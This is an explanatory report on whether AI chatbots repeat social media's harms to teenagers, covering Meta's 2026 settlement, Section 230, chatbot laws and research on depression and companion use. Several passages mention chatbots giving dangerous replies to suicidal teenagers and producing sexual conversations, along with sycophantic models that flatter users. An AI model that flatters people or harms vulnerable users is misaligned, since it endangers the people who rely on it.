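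The $18 billion usually cited is the most Meta could pay. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company is committed to paying about $12.7 billion over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying matching sums. Meta says it involved its competitors because teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This argument is reasonable, and it also suits Meta's interest in not being the only company to lose teenagers' time.

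Meta must limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block both apps for them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, and neither applies to direct messages. Meta must also hide the number of likes, mute most notifications during school hours and offer a non-personalised feed. The California Attorney General's office (2026), in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, adds that an independent auditor will check compliance and that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The terms that Meta and California list do not mention Meta's chatbots.

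Instagram's earlier teen accounts were a company policy that Meta could have changed. The settlement's terms are legally binding, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) emphasised, but they are still being phased in. Meta has four months from the settlement's effective date to offer the non-personalised feed, six months for most of the other changes and a year for the main age checks, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Enforceable protections for teenagers are therefore arriving about 16 years after Instagram's launch.

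James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, saw the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, was more critical. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" and does little about how Meta's recommendations affect teenagers. He also objected that limiting something harmful to two hours doesn't stop it from being harmful.

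### Section 230

One reason social media companies went so long without binding limits is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a stranger posts something cruel about a teenager on Instagram, the family can generally sue the stranger but not Meta.

The states avoided much of this problem by suing over Meta's own conduct, such as its notifications, feed design and public statements about safety. This may also help explain why the settlement focuses on time limits and like counts and includes little about which posts teenagers see.

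A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection, because nobody else wrote the reply. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can respond that the user's prompts shaped the answer. Character.AI has a somewhat better version of this argument, since its users write many of the characters. But it did not rely on Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, and no higher court has settled whether the law covers chatbots.

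Garcia got past the motion to dismiss in seven months, while the states' lawsuit against Meta took nearly three years to reach trial. The size of the Meta case explains some of the difference. Even so, if courts keep treating chatbots as products, AI companies will face the threat of damages much earlier than social media companies did, which could make them add protections sooner. A higher court could still remove that threat by accepting the free speech defence.

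### Regulators and lawmakers

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

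Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September, five days after the commission announced its inquiry. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently. Instagram had similarly promised parental controls in December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate. Both companies had a strong reason to have something to announce, though the timing doesn't prove that either hearing caused the change.

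California passed SB 243 the following month, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by violations can sue. The law came about three years after Character.AI and ChatGPT launched, whereas California's law on addictive social media feeds came nearly 14 years after Instagram launched. SB 243 also followed a death, and Garcia had campaigned for it.

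Other states are following. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that many copy rules written for social media. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as acting where Congress has not. The Trump administration objects that separate state rules could slow American AI companies.

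Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House passed a package of bills on children's online safety, which faced a competing measure in the Senate (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). That month, two senators proposed federal safety and privacy rules for chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A Senate committee later approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots, but several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two sides had not agreed by October, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described a further push for a minimum age on social media. In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass something through the annual defence bill before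 the new Congress begins in January (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

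## Where chatbots differ from social media, and what is known about harm

Segall's comparison holds only if social media harmed teenagers and chatbots harm them in a similar way. Courts have not settled either point for teenagers in general. A jury has found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, but a verdict covers only the people who sued. Surveys and experiments provide broader evidence, but researchers still disagree about what it shows.

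### The dispute over social media

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, has made the best-known case against social media, most recently with his colleague Zachary Rausch. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask separately whether social media is reasonably safe for teenagers and whether its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the later rise in depression and anxiety. They conclude that it is unsafe and probably contributed to the rise, but concede that their evidence does not prove the second conclusion.

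Haidt and Rausch say they are arguing for the prosecution, and they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, which is whether harm is more likely than not. They reason that a mistaken restriction would only make children wait a few years for an account, while wrongly judging social media safe could leave millions of them worse off. This argument may understate what some teenagers would lose. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52% of teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported through tough times.

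The dispute over social media's harms is mostly about depression and anxiety, and some other harms are not disputed. When Arturo Béjar studied Instagram users for Meta, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, and 28% had witnessed bullying.

In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. The psychologist Candice Odgers, one of Haidt's main critics, thinks this kind of link arises because young people who already have mental-health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch answer with studies that follow teenagers over time. Most of the recent studies they consider good find that heavy use predicts later depression, although some find that depression also predicts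 later use.

Other critics accept that there is a link but think it is tiny. A 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, described in Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, found that digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing (a correlation of roughly 0.06), about as much as eating potatoes. Haidt and Rausch object that such averages mix girls with boys and social media with all other screen use. They cite a review of 226 studies that found a correlation close to zero between social media use and overall wellbeing, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

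Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. Researchers randomly assign some people to cut down on social media and others to carry on as usual, then compare the two groups. The table gives the average results of three reviews of such experiments. Haidt and Rausch report two of these results, one from the psychologist Chris Ferguson, whose conclusions they reject, and one from a larger review they prefer. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) gives the third, adjusted for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

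| Review | Studies | Outcome | Average benefit of cutting down, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | Mixed measures of wellbeing | 0.09 (range of uncertainty −0.02 to 0.20) |
| Review preferred by Haidt and Rausch | 32 | Depression | 0.19 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| | | Wellbeing | 0.22 |
| May and colleagues | 10 | Depression | 0.25 (range of uncertainty 0.10 to 0.41) |

If symptoms follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.25 means the average person who cut down ended up better off than about 60% of those who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Ferguson's average is smaller partly because it includes very short breaks. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel slightly worse, while longer ones helped by about 0.16.

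Whether these effects matter depends partly on how many people they reach. According to WellBeing International's summary, the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, believes that an effect of 0.09, which many scholars would call trivial, could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people.

The experiments may also miss part of the effect, because removing one person at a time cannot measure what would happen if a whole school left. A student who quits Instagram alone still has classmates who organise their social lives there. In a 2023 study that Haidt and Rausch describe, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked how much they would want if most other students on campus quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have paid to get everyone off.

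Experiments on ordinary teenagers are also scarce. The organisers of a trial in Bradford, England, call it the world's first to test social media limits among healthy teenagers. They plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, cap social media use for some of them for six weeks from autumn 2026, and measure anxiety, sleep and bullying, according to Yorkshire & Humber ARC, a research body supporting the trial. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that families in a British government pilot have already described better sleep and concentration. But the pilot was a qualitative study of 309 households, and people who know they have cut down may expect to feel better.

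Social media is also only one influence among many. The World Happiness Report (2026) estimates that for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school goes with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. Expert reviews also rely on different evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three high-profile reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

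The experiments are fairly good evidence that cutting down on social media for more than a week slightly eases depression on average. The evidence that social media caused much of a generation's decline in mental health is much weaker. Segall's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a product can need better protections for teenagers whether or not it changed national trends.

### How many teenagers use chatbots as companions

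Pew's figure of 64% is the share of American teenagers who have used any chatbot for any purpose. They most often use chatbots to look up information and get help with schoolwork. About 12% have used them for emotional support or advice, Huamani and Ortutay report.

Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had interacted with an AI companion and that 52% were regular users. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, cites both figures in her argument for regulation, *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*.

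The two surveys measured different things. Pew's 12% covers teenagers who used chatbots for emotional support, while Common Sense's 72% includes anyone who had tried a companion even once. Common Sense also defined companions broadly enough to include a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager used for personal conversation. The 72% is higher than Pew's figure for all chatbots, although Common Sense ran its survey several months earlier and companions are only one kind of chatbot. Either teenagers understood the questions differently or the samples differed. Pew's 12% is the better guide to how many teenagers rely on chatbots emotionally, and it would still amount to more than two million Americans.

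International surveys fall between these numbers. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

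Most of Gallup's respondents were not especially devoted to their AI companions. In most countries, people rated the quality of the relationship as medium more often than high or low. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated it as high, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so people can have both an AI companion and human friends.

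### Chatbots and loneliness

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that the finding could not show whether AI companionship affected their social lives, loneliness had led them to AI, or something else explained both. Odgers raises the same difficulty about social media, and a survey taken at one moment cannot resolve it.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence on the chatbot than open-ended ones.

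The trial's best-known result is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Even without these limits, a trial of adults would not show how 14-year-olds respond.

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are a different kind of evidence. The record of a conversation can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager a dangerous answer, which is reason enough for a company to fix the chatbot, but not whether the teenager would have lived without it or how many others got a good answer and came to no harm. Researchers would have to compare many distressed teenagers over time, including those who never used a chatbot, to answer those questions.

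Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, urged researchers to correct the persistent weaknesses of social media studies before producing a large body of similar research on AI. One lesson is to ask what young people do as well as how long they do it. The World Happiness Report found that using the internet for communication, news, learning and creating content was associated with higher life satisfaction, while social media, gaming and browsing for fun were associated with lower satisfaction. A study that records only time spent with a chatbot cannot distinguish an hour of algebra from an hour with an imaginary boyfriend.

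### A conversation without other people

Many of the undisputed harms of social media come from other people. On Instagram, a classmate can humiliate a teenager in public, or a stranger can send sexual messages. With a one-to-one chatbot, the danger comes from what the company's own software writes, such as the sexual conversations that Meta's rules once allowed. No classmates or strangers take part, and there are no like counts to compare with someone else's.

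Because a chatbot conversation involves no other people, a teenager can also leave a chatbot without losing touch with friends who still use it. The trap that made American students want everyone to quit Instagram together should therefore be weaker. Attachment to the chatbot itself may instead keep a teenager using it, and friends cannot share that attachment and may know nothing about it.

Both sides of the policy debate cite this privacy. Bernstein warns that parents are less likely to learn about a child's conversations with a chatbot than about activity on social media, which involves other people. Ambrose, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out that some young people want to ask about their sexuality, health or relationships without telling anyone at home. She opposes requiring companies to collect logs of children's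 chats, partly because some parents do not have their child's best interests in mind.

Chatbots also differ from social media in their use for schoolwork. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that it is "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI for teenagers than those of social media. Teenagers use chatbots for tutoring and legitimate homework help, although some also use them to cheat.

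Haidt is more worried about "cognitive offloading", in which teenagers let a chatbot do their thinking, in schoolwork and elsewhere. He also fears the attachments children may form. He told the same reporters that "AI is a much bigger threat to children even than social media". This is a prediction, and there is much less evidence for it than he and Rausch have gathered on social media. But a comparison based on addictive feeds would miss the possible harm from offloading, because a child could stop practising difficult work without spending long on a chatbot.

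### Help for people in distress

When a distressed teenager writes to a chatbot, it can encourage them to call someone or agree that nobody would understand. Because the chatbot answers the teenager directly, a bad reply is more dangerous, but a good one might also help.

Segall has acknowledged that chatbots could help people who cannot afford a therapist. Ambrose notes that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, that stigma and cost keep others from seeking care, and that a chatbot is available at night, when friends and relatives may not be.

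The availability of chatbots is a weak argument for using them if the help they give is poor. Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, an October 2026 research summary, reports that experts have labelled most mental-health chatbots unsafe for that purpose. It also describes possible benefits from robots that help autistic children practise social skills, but cautions that the robots may help some children avoid difficult situations with people.

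Ambrose favours a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental-health chatbots. The law also requires testing to show that a chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is sensible for a specialised product, but it will not protect teenagers who confide in the general-purpose chatbots they use for homework.

Segall's guest for her episode on MIT's companion research was Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers on the MIT and OpenAI trial. Pataranutaporn works with a team that has designed a label for AI products, modelled on the nutrition labels on food. According to iHeart, the label is meant to help parents and users judge which products will help them. The episode also covered the question of why so many people seek intimacy from software.

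### Time limits, bans and age checks

Kreps thinks a daily time limit like the one in Meta's settlement suits AI poorly because it would also restrict beneficial uses. Her objection is strong for ChatGPT, where a student might reach the limit while revising for an exam, but weaker for companion apps built for entertainment and intimacy.

Ambrose argues against applying social media rules to chatbots, and considers those rules flawed even for social media. She says time limits override parents, require more age checks and are easy to evade with a second account. She also argues that bans would cut young people off from support, that strict age checks would make adults reveal their identities, and that all these measures could conflict with the right to free speech. She objects to calling chatbots addictive because research has not linked them to harm on the scale of cigarettes.

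Parts of this argument are persuasive, especially on privacy. But a product can need safety rules without being as dangerous as tobacco. It is also too early to say that the social media remedies have failed, because Meta is still phasing in its limits. Several countries, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, have only recently enacted or begun preparing restrictions on children's accounts, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. The weakest part is Ambrose's defence of flattering chatbots. She argues for leaving the feature alone because a study found that people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. As with the GPT-4o update, users' approval is a poor guide to what is safe for a child.

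Ambrose would rather have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps could recognise an underage user without collecting identity documents. She also wants better parental controls, procedures for conversations about suicide, and more research. But the device setting would be optional, so, like OpenAI's first parental controls, it would protect only children whose parents used it.

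Bernstein draws the opposite lesson from social media. She wrote before Ambrose, but her essay answers the central objection. She argues that regulators should reuse the social media rules because companion companies also profit from engagement, and that they should act while those companies' business models are still changing. She would limit notifications and stop chatbots from telling children that they will always be there for them. She would also consider a minimum age, which lawmakers could remove if the benefits later proved greater than the risks. Time limits are not among her main proposals, so Kreps's objection does not apply to most of her case.

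Ambrose and Bernstein both support procedures for suicidal users and tools for parents, but Bernstein thinks parental tools work better alongside direct restrictions on companies. They disagree more sharply about which products to cover. Ambrose wants lawmakers to separate companions from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to put extra limits on what general-purpose chatbots may say about suicide unless they meet a safety standard. Bernstein would regulate human-like features wherever they appear. Her approach fits the evidence better, because teenagers form attachments to general-purpose chatbots too, and Adam Raine was using ChatGPT.

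Bernstein's claim about timing is more questionable. She says companions are not yet a mainstream part of youth culture, but she also cites the finding that 52% of teenagers use them regularly. If that figure is right, the opportunity she describes was already closing when she wrote.

She accepts that acting early could mean losing benefits nobody has discovered yet. Ambrose fears this loss and wants Congress to pay for studies of how companions affect children. Good studies are needed, but waiting for them is also risky. The Bradford trial was due to begin 16 years after Instagram's launch, when Instagram's first teenage users were already adults.
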